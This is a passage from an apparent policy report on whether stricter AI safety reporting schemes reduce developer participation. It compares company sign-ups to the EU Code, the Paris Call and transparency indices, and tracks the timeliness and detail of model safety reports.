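The EU Code demands more than the other schemes, and the AI Office oversees it. Signatories give the office a safety framework that meets set criteria and describe how they intend each model to behave. They must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity. The EU AI Act's duties apply to companies whether or not they sign the Code.

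More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025. Of the nine leading developers that the Future of Life Institute tracks, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed all of it. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had taken no public position by June 2026.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Among the five schemes, this is the clearest case of a major developer refusing because it considered the requirements excessive. The legal uncertainty Kaplan cited is one of the burdens that could raise the threshold for disclosure.

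xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. It said that other parts of the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright rules an overreach. The chapter it accepted contains the most demanding requirements on dangerous abilities, including risk assessment and incident reporting. xAI's decision is therefore weak evidence that strict safety reporting drives companies away, although by skipping the transparency chapter it also avoided a set of requirements for documenting its models.

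The drafters relaxed the Code before companies signed. A draft in early 2025 made it optional to assess some risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected. It is unclear how much of this was meant to win signatures, because the drafters were also responding to comments from academics, nonprofits and governments. Meta still refused to sign, and there is no way to know how many signatories would have refused the earlier version.

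Meta refused to sign the Code, but in April 2026 it released a new framework with more detail on how it identifies threats, and it promised to publish a description of how it intends its models to behave. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta was one of five developers that published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and EU approached. Meta may therefore have been preparing for laws that applied to it whether or not it signed the Code.

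### The Hiroshima questionnaire and the Paris Call

Meta also submitted nothing to the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, and neither did xAI or Mistral. This framework comes closest to providing comparable public reports, because every participant answers the same questions in seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management, and the full answers are on the OECD's website. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind submitted substantive answers.

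Three of the six leading developers based in G7 countries completed the Hiroshima questionnaire. All six had signed the Seoul commitments, but signing takes much less work than completing a questionnaire. A fairer comparison is with the safety frameworks published under the Seoul commitments. The six companies published five of these, even though a framework is arguably harder to write than answers to the questionnaire.

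Companies may have seen little reward in answering the questionnaire. The G7 updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but the leaders' statements at their summit the following month did not mention it, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. By contrast, publishing a safety framework fulfilled a promise that journalists and researchers were tracking, and some of the same companies also needed one for the EU Code or California's law.

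The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026, leaves developers much more freedom. They promise to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to be able to shut down models within their control. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk.

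The Call includes one promise that could become demanding. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardized format "to ensure comparability", and to build a public repository for them. The text has no deadline for either, and companies could presumably decide which findings are sensitive.

Governments' lists of the Paris declaration's signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, and notes that others could still join. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, lists nine countries but only nine companies, because it omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. Sakana may have withdrawn, or the omission may be a mistake.

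The scheme's demands do not easily explain Google's absence. Google had already signed the EU Code, which requires much more, and its AI division had answered the Hiroshima questionnaire, which makes companies easier to compare. The US government did not sign the Paris Call either, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. Diplomacy could have influenced Google and Meta, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, which are also American, signed.

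### Weakened promises to pause

Some companies have stayed in a scheme while weakening their own policies. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Its reviewers found that some companies had made their obligations depend on what competitors do.

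Anthropic's change to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the best-documented case. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the earlier policy committed the company to stop training a model that reached a set threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released a third version without that promise. The new policy lets the company justify going ahead partly by comparing its models and safeguards with those of competitors. If that comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the decision. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still had an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

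Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for dropping its promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In the policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

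The argument is reasonable as a prediction of what happens when one company pauses alone. It is less convincing as a reason to drop a promise to pause, because such a promise matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and competition is the most obvious reason it would. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy was binding. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely regard the change as a broken commitment.

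OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards in response to risks that other companies' models already create, but only if the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than those of the other companies. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had retreated from its own. The chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

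Rules that tie a company's safeguards to those of its competitors can lower standards across an industry even if every company follows its own policy. Suppose three companies have safeguards of strength 10 and a fourth has safeguards of strength 4. If each of the three may lower its safeguards to one point above the weakest rival's, all three can drop to 5. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not increase makes such a decline less likely, but the condition only works if someone measures overall risk.

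Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Stelling and colleagues had found in 2025 that some frameworks had become weaker without clear justification, and that several companies measured risk relative to competitors. This support is only partly independent, because the Institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence to assess frameworks. But the policies are public, so readers can check the changes at Anthropic and the conditions at OpenAI without relying on the reviewers' opinions.

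The Institute still lists all four companies as signatories of the Seoul commitments with published frameworks, so the number of signatories is unaffected. But signatories agreed that a framework should commit them not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. A company that replaces such a commitment with permission to weigh its competitors' behavior has given up much of what it agreed to.

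Anthropic's new policy commits it to publish a risk report every three to six months and sets out a procedure for external review. The company dropped a promise about its conduct that could have slowed it down, but made detailed promises about disclosure. This is good evidence that companies abandon promises like the first, but not that they abandon promises to report.

Strict reporting could still contribute to weaker promises. If a framework commits a company to a fixed response at a precise threshold, and the company must publish its test results, outsiders can see when it breaks that commitment. A company that expects to cross the threshold then has a reason to rewrite the framework first. The timing of Anthropic's change would fit this explanation, but the company has cited competition and regulation as its reasons and has not blamed reporting requirements.

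Companies have since moved toward promising to pause together. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. All three would want several companies in several countries, including the US and China, to stop at the same time on terms that outsiders could verify. Countries face a similar problem in Barrett's model of pollution treaties.

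### Do stricter schemes have fewer members?

A fair comparison between schemes has to follow the same companies through all of them, so the next table covers the six leading developers based in G7 countries. Google includes Google DeepMind.

| Developer | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Hiroshima, 2025 | EU Code, 2025 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
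| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | No | One chapter | No |
| Mistral | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Four of the six developers signed the whole EU Code and a fifth signed part of it, while only three signed the Paris Call. If stricter requirements were the main reason for staying out, the Code would have the fewest signatories and the Paris Call close to the most. The absences from the White House commitments have a simpler explanation, since xAI and Mistral both started in 2023.

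Participation differed more consistently between companies than between schemes. Anthropic and OpenAI joined all five schemes. Meta joined the first two, which consisted of broad promises, but none of the three that followed. Of all the companies' records, Meta's best fits the idea that reporting requirements drive companies away, especially as Meta publicly objected to the EU Code's demands. But all three later schemes began after the US changed administrations in January 2025, and Meta may have become less willing to join international schemes of any kind. Its absence from the Paris Call, which had loose terms, fits that explanation better than it fits an objection to reporting requirements.

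The club model from the previous section can explain the pattern if the benefits of joining vary. Signing the EU Code gives a company an easier way to show that it complies with the law in a large market, so signing can be worthwhile even if the burden is heavy. The Paris Call offers little beyond favorable publicity. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured what each company expected to gain, and one could explain almost any set of signatures by assuming suitable benefits.

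With so few companies, single decisions can also change the result. Google and xAI account for the entire difference in membership between the EU Code and the Paris Call. If Google had signed the Call and xAI were counted as refusing the Code, the Code and the Call would each have four members. The Call was less than a month old in early December 2026 and still open to new signatures, so the list of absent companies may change.

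Most leading developers signed the EU Code, so demanding requirements do not always keep them away. These cases also show that undemanding requirements do not guarantee that everyone joins. They can't show how many developers a given increase in rigor would drive away, because the schemes also differ in sponsor, timing and legal backing. The G7's 2026 update of the Hiroshima framework might provide a better test if it made the questionnaire substantially harder to complete and if researchers compare the companies that answered before and after.

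## Did fewer developers cooperate when outsiders scored them on one scale?

Fewer developers cooperated in 2025 than in 2024. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by a team based at Stanford University, ranks AI developers by how much they disclose. In 2024 the team asked 19 companies to report in detail on their models, and 14 did. In 2025 it rewrote its questions, made several of them stricter and asked 23 companies, but only seven sent reports. This is the closest thing in AI to a direct test of whether stricter, more comparable reporting reduces participation, but it is a weak test. The team also changed which companies it asked, and lawsuits and competition gave companies other reasons to disclose less.

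### A hundred yes-or-no questions

Foundation models are general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that companies adapt to many uses. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) states that it aims to encourage developers to share more information and that its questions will be adjusted as the field changes.

The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company earns one point for each one it satisfies. One indicator in the first edition was whether a company discloses the wages of the people who produce its training data. Two members of the team score every indicator separately and settle disagreements by discussion. They then send each company its scores, and the company can object or supply more information.

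Companies earn points for disclosing information, whatever it reveals. A company that reported paying low wages would score higher on that item than one that paid well but didn't disclose it.

The indicators cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use after release. Only some concern safety, so the total can mislead anyone who reads it as a safety score. In 2025, Writer, which sells models to businesses, scored 72 and Anthropic scored 46. But Anthropic earned 60% of the points for disclosing risks and 80% of those for disclosing safeguards, while Writer earned 40% of each. More than half of Writer's lead came from questions about resources, such as data and computing power, where Anthropic earned at most three of 34 points.

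### From 14 reports to seven

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 100, of which nine unchanged |
| Companies asked for a report | None | 19 | 23 |
| Companies that sent one | – | 14 | 7 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Source of information | Public documents | Company reports | Company reports for seven, public documents for six |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |

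In 2023, the team searched for public information itself, so companies had to do nothing. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) explains that the team switched to company reports to avoid missing information, reduce guesswork and save work. This asked far more of companies, but about three-quarters of them agreed. They disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which raised the average score by 14.2 points. Some said they took part because their customers had asked for more transparency.

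01.AI, Cohere, Databricks, Inflection and xAI sent no report in 2024. Bommasani and colleagues don't give those companies' reasons, but they report why participants left individual questions unanswered. Some feared lawsuits over their training data or wanted to protect trade secrets. Others would have had to pay to produce the information, or needed approval from lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives to release it.

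*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 55 new indicators, 36 adapted from old ones and nine that were unchanged. Some questions became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point with a vague description of its model's abilities, such as "text generation", but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. To earn credit for a test that outsiders could reproduce, it had to publish the code and prompts.

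The 2025 edition was more rigorous on several questions but easier in other ways. The team asked for a company's five largest sources of each kind of data instead of all of them. A company that depended on a supplier for information, such as a cloud provider's energy use, could earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier.

The results page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that participation fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The fall was smaller among companies that the team had asked before. Wan and colleagues name 22 of the 23 companies they contacted in 2025, and 14 of those had also received the 2024 request. Eleven of the 14 sent a report in 2024 and seven did in 2025, so participation fell from 79% to 50%. The other eight named companies, which include Apple, Nvidia and DeepSeek, had not been asked in 2024, and none of them sent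 a report.

Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI sent reports in 2024 but not in 2025. All four had scored close to the 2024 average. Amazon, which had the lowest 2024 score of the companies the team asked again, sent another report. Among the health plans described earlier, by contrast, the lowest scorers were the most likely to withdraw. One plausible reason is that a health plan's score reflected how well it cared for patients, while a company can raise its transparency score just by disclosing more.

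Among the companies that Wan and colleagues name as neither reporting nor scored, seven declined, and Stability AI and Zhipu AI did not reply. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this kind of transparency did not suit companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers in 2025 all sell to businesses. The lack of time is consistent with detailed reporting deterring companies, but none of the three gave the stricter questions as a reason.

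### Why 37, 58 and 41 are not one series

The rise from 37 to 58 came mostly from asking companies for information, and without the new disclosures the 2024 average would have been about 44. The fall from 58 to 41 has several causes, because the team changed the questions, the companies and, for some companies, how it gathered information. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), written by four members of the team, includes a similar caution about the new criteria alongside its headline figures.

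Much of the fall comes from scoring different companies. The five developers that appeared only in the 2024 edition averaged about 63, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, first scored in 2025, averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from 55 to 49, a drop of six points, compared with 17 for all companies scored.

| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score | Change | Sent a report in 2025? |
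|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Yes |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Yes |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | No |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Yes |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Yes |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | No |

Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores fell. The average drop was 12.75 points for the four that sent reports in 2025 (Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and 21 points for the two that did not (Anthropic and Mistral). This seems to suggest that companies that stopped cooperating also became less transparent.

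The list leaves out AI21 Labs, which sent a report and whose score fell by nine points. Including it lowers the average fall among reporting companies to 12 points. Also including IBM and Writer, whose scores rose, lowers it to about two. A comparison of how reporting and non-reporting companies' scores changed should include those that improved.

Only two companies are in the non-reporting group, and Mistral accounts for most of the group's fall. Anthropic's score fell by less than those of OpenAI, Meta, Google and AI21 Labs, all of which sent reports. Even among the seven companies whose scores fell, six of the 21 pairs had an average fall of at least 21 points, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance.

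The method also favors companies that write their own reports, because they can include information that outsiders could not find. Anthropic and Mistral would therefore probably have lost points even if they had published as much as before. Mistral had also changed its approach to releases, entering a model that anyone could download in 2024 but a closed model in 2025.

Among the seven companies that reported in both years, the average score fell only from 56 to 54, despite the stricter questions. Five of the seven scored lower, but IBM's rise of 31 points kept the average from falling further. Harder questions can't explain all of the decline, because some of these companies stopped disclosing facts they had given a year earlier. For example, in 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither disclosed that information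 in 2025.

### Lawsuits, rivals and customers

Copyright suits gave companies a reason to stop describing their training data whether or not the index became stricter. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such suit. Legal risk also appears to have mattered before the index became stricter. Between 2023 and 2024, when the questions stayed the same and most companies cooperated, the average score for giving outsiders access to training data fell from 20% to 7%, while scores rose in every other area.

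Competition probably had a similar effect. Google told the team that disclosing how much computing power it used could help rivals work out its methods and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic said the information for 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary. Companies have invested heavily in computing power since 2024, so they have more to lose by revealing how they use it.

These pressures don't affect every developer equally. IBM disclosed that one of its models cost about $10 million to build, a small sum by the standards of the leading developers, so its methods may be less valuable to competitors. IBM also sells to businesses, which want to know whether a model's training data could expose them to legal claims. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, although it had only summarized its existing practices in response to the Seoul commitments, which called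 for a safety framework.

The Stanford HAI article attributes the wide range of scores mainly to companies' own priorities, because industry-wide pressures can't explain why some disclose so much more than others. That is a fair reading, but those priorities also depend on what customers want and what rivals could learn. For instance, Wan and colleagues found that the developers thought to use the most computing power disclosed the least about it. The Stanford center has partnerships with IBM and Google, which the team says did not affect its scoring.

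To isolate the effect of stricter questions, the researchers would have had to send the old questions to some companies and the new ones to others in the same year. A 2026 edition with the 2025 questions would at least show whether participation recovers once the questions stop changing. The team had not published one by early December 2026. Wan and colleagues' 2025 paper appeared in a journal in 2026, but it still describes the 2025 edition. They expected scores to rise in the next edition because the EU requires developers to summarize their training data, and that would make a recovery in participation hard to interpret too.

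### Who answers the AI Safety Index survey?

The Future of Life Institute uses a different method for its AI Safety Index. It gathers evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing, and gives it to a panel of seven outside experts. The experts grade companies on what they do as well as what they disclose, and each expert decides how to weight the indicators. The Institute converts the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to zero for an F, and averages them.

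The Institute also sends companies a 35-question survey about matters they seldom make public, such as whistleblower protections, outside testing and the internal use of new models. In the summer 2026 edition, five of the nine companies answered. They averaged 1.83, with Anthropic at 2.66, OpenAI at 2.28, Google DeepMind at 2.01, Meta at 1.32 and Z.ai at 0.88. The four that did not answer averaged 0.58, with Alibaba Cloud at 0.87, xAI at 0.65, DeepSeek at 0.47 and Mistral at 0.33.

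Part of the 1.25-point gap arises because answering the survey is itself an indicator. This direct effect is probably small, since answering is one of ten indicators in one of six areas. If the experts weighted everything equally, full marks for it would add about 0.07 points to a company's score. The indirect effect could be larger, because the experts also see the answers when they grade other indicators. For example, the evidence that Anthropic had put most of its safety framework into practice came from its own survey response.

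Companies with better practices have more to gain by describing them, so the gap may reflect which companies choose to answer more than how answering affects a grade. The average also depends heavily on the three leading American developers. Z.ai answered and Alibaba Cloud did not, yet their scores differ by only 0.01.

Participation in this survey fell although its requirements were not much stricter. The Institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition, added two, and changed the survey mainly by asking for more detail about companies' ties to their outside testers. xAI answered the previous survey but not this one. It may have objected to the extra detail, but its earlier grade of D or a lack of interest would also explain why it did not respond.

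Companies that cooperate with one group of outsiders don't always cooperate with another. Meta refused to sign the EU Code and stayed out of the Hiroshima reporting framework, but it sent a report for the 2025 transparency index and answered the Institute's survey. The transparency report required answers to 100 questions, which weakens the idea that Meta avoids detailed reporting as such. Anthropic joined all five of the schemes in the previous section but did not write a transparency report. Mistral signed the EU Code but did not write a transparency report or answer the survey.

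### Should outsiders score companies that decline?

In 2024, the ranking left out companies that declined to report. Cohere and Inflection had both received scores in 2023, but readers of the 2024 results could not tell whether they had improved. In 2025, the team chose six important developers that had not sent reports and scored them on public information. Under the earlier rule, the ranking would have omitted Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, and the average score would have shown only a small decline, to 54 instead of 41.

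Companies also gain less by staying silent if those that decline are scored, because a published low score partly replaces the skeptical buyers that unraveling depends on. However, the 2025 team left ten of the 16 non-reporting companies unscored, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, so it applied this pressure unevenly.

A draft score can also prompt a response from companies that did not write a report. Anthropic and DeepSeek did not write reports in 2025, but both responded when the team sent them the reports it had prepared on them. Across all 13 companies, the response stage raised scores by an average of 9.7 points. A company that already publishes a lot may see little need to do more. Anthropic ranked fourth without writing a report, ahead of Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which all wrote one.

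The main objection is that a low score for a company that doesn't report may reflect its unwillingness to answer rather than its safety or even its usual openness. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to information that only the companies had. They also compared the two groups on six indicators that anyone can check, such as whether a model's weights are available to download. The reporting companies averaged 4.6 of the six points and the others 3.5, so the others were somewhat less open, but by much less than the total scores suggest.

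The 2025 transparency index also supports the earlier suspicion that some White House signatories scored zero on protecting model weights because they had not disclosed their security measures. Eight of the 13 companies in the index described their measures, in some cases because the index team asked.

The objection applies more strongly to the AI Safety Index, because its experts judge the content of the answers. OpenAI told the Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents. The Institute recorded that it had found no information for xAI. If experts mark down an admission and a lack of information equally, a company with a weak policy gains nothing by disclosing it. The Institute acknowledges that, because it relies on public information, it cannot easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

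Researchers could reduce the problem by scoring information that was already public separately from information disclosed during the process, as Bommasani and colleagues did in 2024. If they split every company's score this way, including the scores of companies that decline, a reader could compare Anthropic's public record with OpenAI's on equal terms and see separately which of them had answered the team's questions.

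## Do safety reports become later, thinner or vaguer when more is expected of them?

Some safety reports have become later, thinner or vaguer. In 2025, Google and xAI released leading models weeks before publishing safety reports on them, and OpenAI decided that one new model did not need a report. Developers also write less than they used to about bias and environmental impact. But the leading companies' reports on dangerous abilities have become much more detailed, and Google and xAI both published more after critics complained. There is little direct evidence that higher expectations make companies report less, and most of it comes from interviews.

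### From short model cards to long system cards

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and other researchers proposed model cards, short documents that developers would attach to each trained model to explain what it was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. Some companies later adopted system cards, which also cover the filters and other safeguards around a model. As models became more capable, developers added tests of whether the models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and the leading companies' cards became much longer.

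Most model cards contain far less. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing needs and performance scores. About 65% mentioned safety tests, often superficially, and only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how outsiders can understand what happens inside the model. Together, the cards used 947 different section titles, including 97 for usage information.

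Mamirov and colleagues also used language models to score the completeness of public documents for 50 models. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic each scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. But a document can cover every subject in little detail. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave xAI a D− for risk assessment and noted that the company had published no data on whether its models could speed up AI research.

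*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) searched the cards of models that anyone can download for safety terms, and found that the terms a card contained depended more on the developer than on the model's popularity. If public attention made companies more guarded, cards for popular models should differ from cards for obscure ones. However, the search counted only keywords, and many of the safety sections it covered were general disclaimers.

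### Three disputed releases in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in late March 2025 and described it as its most capable yet. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists the company's earlier promises. In the White House commitments, Google had agreed to report on major new models more powerful than the state of the art, including their dangerous capabilities where it could responsibly do so. It had made similar promises under the G7 code and in Seoul. On 2 April, a spokesperson told *Fortune* that a report was "forthcoming", but Google had still not published it a week later.

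In its six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April, Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon". It included those results in an updated version of the card, dated 9 May. The March model had reached an early-warning level for cyberattack skills, which Google sets well below the level it considers dangerous. Google concluded that the model had not reached the dangerous level, but people had been using it for at least three weeks before the company published this result. Google published a longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), in late June.

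In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. Google replied that it was meeting them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. Much of the dispute was over when the duty to report begins. According to Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. The lawmakers wanted it to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public could use it.

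OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model", according to a news report that AllSides (2025) reproduced. OpenAI said its reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many tests. Excluding GPT-4.1 on those grounds is a fair reading of the White House promise, which covered only models more powerful than those already available. OpenAI also published a long report on o3 in the same week. Still, customers had no safety report for GPT-4.1, which outperformed some of OpenAI's earlier models on programming.

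xAI also released Grok 4 without a system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, about six weeks after the release. It contains seven pages of text, and xAI reported in it that the model's biology skills significantly exceeded those of human experts. The company had added filters to block help with biological weapons, and it judged the overall risk of misuse to be low. Criticism may have prompted the card, but xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU Code, and the card covers versions available to European customers.

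Google and OpenAI defended themselves by disputing which models their promises covered, and neither blamed the burden of reporting. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, told *Fortune* that companies were under more pressure than before to release models quickly. That pressure could delay reports even if nobody asked for more detail, although longer reports take more time to write, which adds to the delay.

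Google used a similar defense in February 2026, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher works with the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises. Google had updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems, and the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. The company first said its evaluations of the older model applied, then added that it had run more tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects the updated mode had already been running on that model.

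A rule that requires a report for every "frontier release" lets a company decide what counts as a frontier model and what counts as a release. Tying the deadline to the date of public access would remove most of that discretion without requiring a longer report.

### Reports on the models of 2026

By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were all publishing cards for their leading models. xAI had followed its Grok 4 card with *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) and a card for Grok 4.6. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI stated that its results came from the final released version unless noted otherwise. This helps readers because many developers test several versions of a model before release.

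Meta disclosed less to begin with. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that Meta's 2025 card for Llama 4 mentioned expert-designed tests related to weapons but gave no numbers. In the Institute's July 2026 index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place but received only a D+ for risk assessment. The three leading Chinese developers, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, all received an F, as did Mistral, though the reviewers credited Alibaba Cloud with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received the highest grade, a C+, so the reviewers had serious objections even to the longest reports.

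### What developers stopped reporting

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, studied 186 reports that developers published with new models since 2018. They scored each report on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. A score of 0 meant the developer reported nothing, 1 meant a vague mention, 2 meant results without much explanation, and 3 meant enough detail to interpret the results.

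Weighting the quarterly figures by the number of models gives an average score of 0.84 for 2022, 0.58 for 2023, 0.55 for 2024 and 0.42 for the first three quarters of 2025. The score for reporting on environmental costs fell most, from 1.71 in 2022 to 0.23 in 2025. However, the overall average rose from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third, when developers released only 11 of the models.

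Reuel and colleagues found that reporting also declined within companies, including Meta, Google and Anthropic, so the lower average does not only reflect the arrival of new developers who report little. Meta reported on bias in detail for Llama 2 and its predecessors but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release.

The researchers also interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that develop models. One said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies reported nothing because they did not want to look bad. Another said their company downplayed bias because of the political climate, and that evaluations often happen only when they help sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulation.

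These interviews are the most direct evidence that companies stay silent when they expect an unfavorable reaction. But they concern the reaction to bad results more than the difficulty of meeting a reporting standard. The study also left out dangerous capabilities in areas such as biology, where the leading companies' reports were growing.

Measurements based on model cards alone can miss cuts that developers make in other documents. *ES-Trace* (2026) tracked what developers of code-writing models disclosed about ethical sourcing, including emissions. Large changes occurred in only 6.9% of comparisons between one release and the next. Someone reading only the cards would have missed 19 of the 40 distinct changes. For example, the technical reports for the first two of four versions of OLMo, an open model, contained evidence about emissions, but the later two reports and all four cards did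 not.

A company can also keep its reports long while weakening the policy they refer to. Louis Yiven Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of developers' safety frameworks. Of the changes, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own announcements and lists of changes did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% if partial mentions count. They did not clearly identify 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. The share of unidentified changes was lower when companies listed more individual changes.

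Zhu used a Claude model for the first round of coding and checked about a third of the rows himself, but nobody else coded the commitments independently. His figures are therefore only a rough estimate of how often companies revise frameworks without telling readers. They also don't show whether companies weakened their commitments because of stricter expectations, competition or changes in the evidence about risk.

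### One virology test in four reports

Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 cards are hard to compare because the companies mostly use different biology tests. Reports from 2025 show that results can't always be compared even when companies use the same test. Four of those reports included a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to solve problems that arise in laboratory work. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table adds xAI's card for Grok 4.

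| | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Pick one correct answer | Pick every correct answer | Pick one correct answer | Text-only questions, answer format not stated |
| Comparison group | Human experts | Human experts | Earlier Gemini models | Human experts |
| Effort to draw out ability | Not fully described | Not fully described | Not fully described | Safeguards removed, little other detail |
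| Threshold for concern | Set internally | Published for each test | Alert level set internally | No score given |
| Outside check | SecureBio ran a harder version later | Outside firms supplied several biology tests | Outsiders tested the model, but Google's May card included only its own results | None reported for biology |

OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on the test. SecureBio found that o3 scored 44% on the harder format, which requires every correct answer. xAI reported 60% for the version of Grok 4 that it sells to businesses but did not state which format it used, so a reader can't tell whether to compare that score with o3's 59% or its 44%.

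The easier format also hid the models' progress in virology. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% in that format, but on the harder version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

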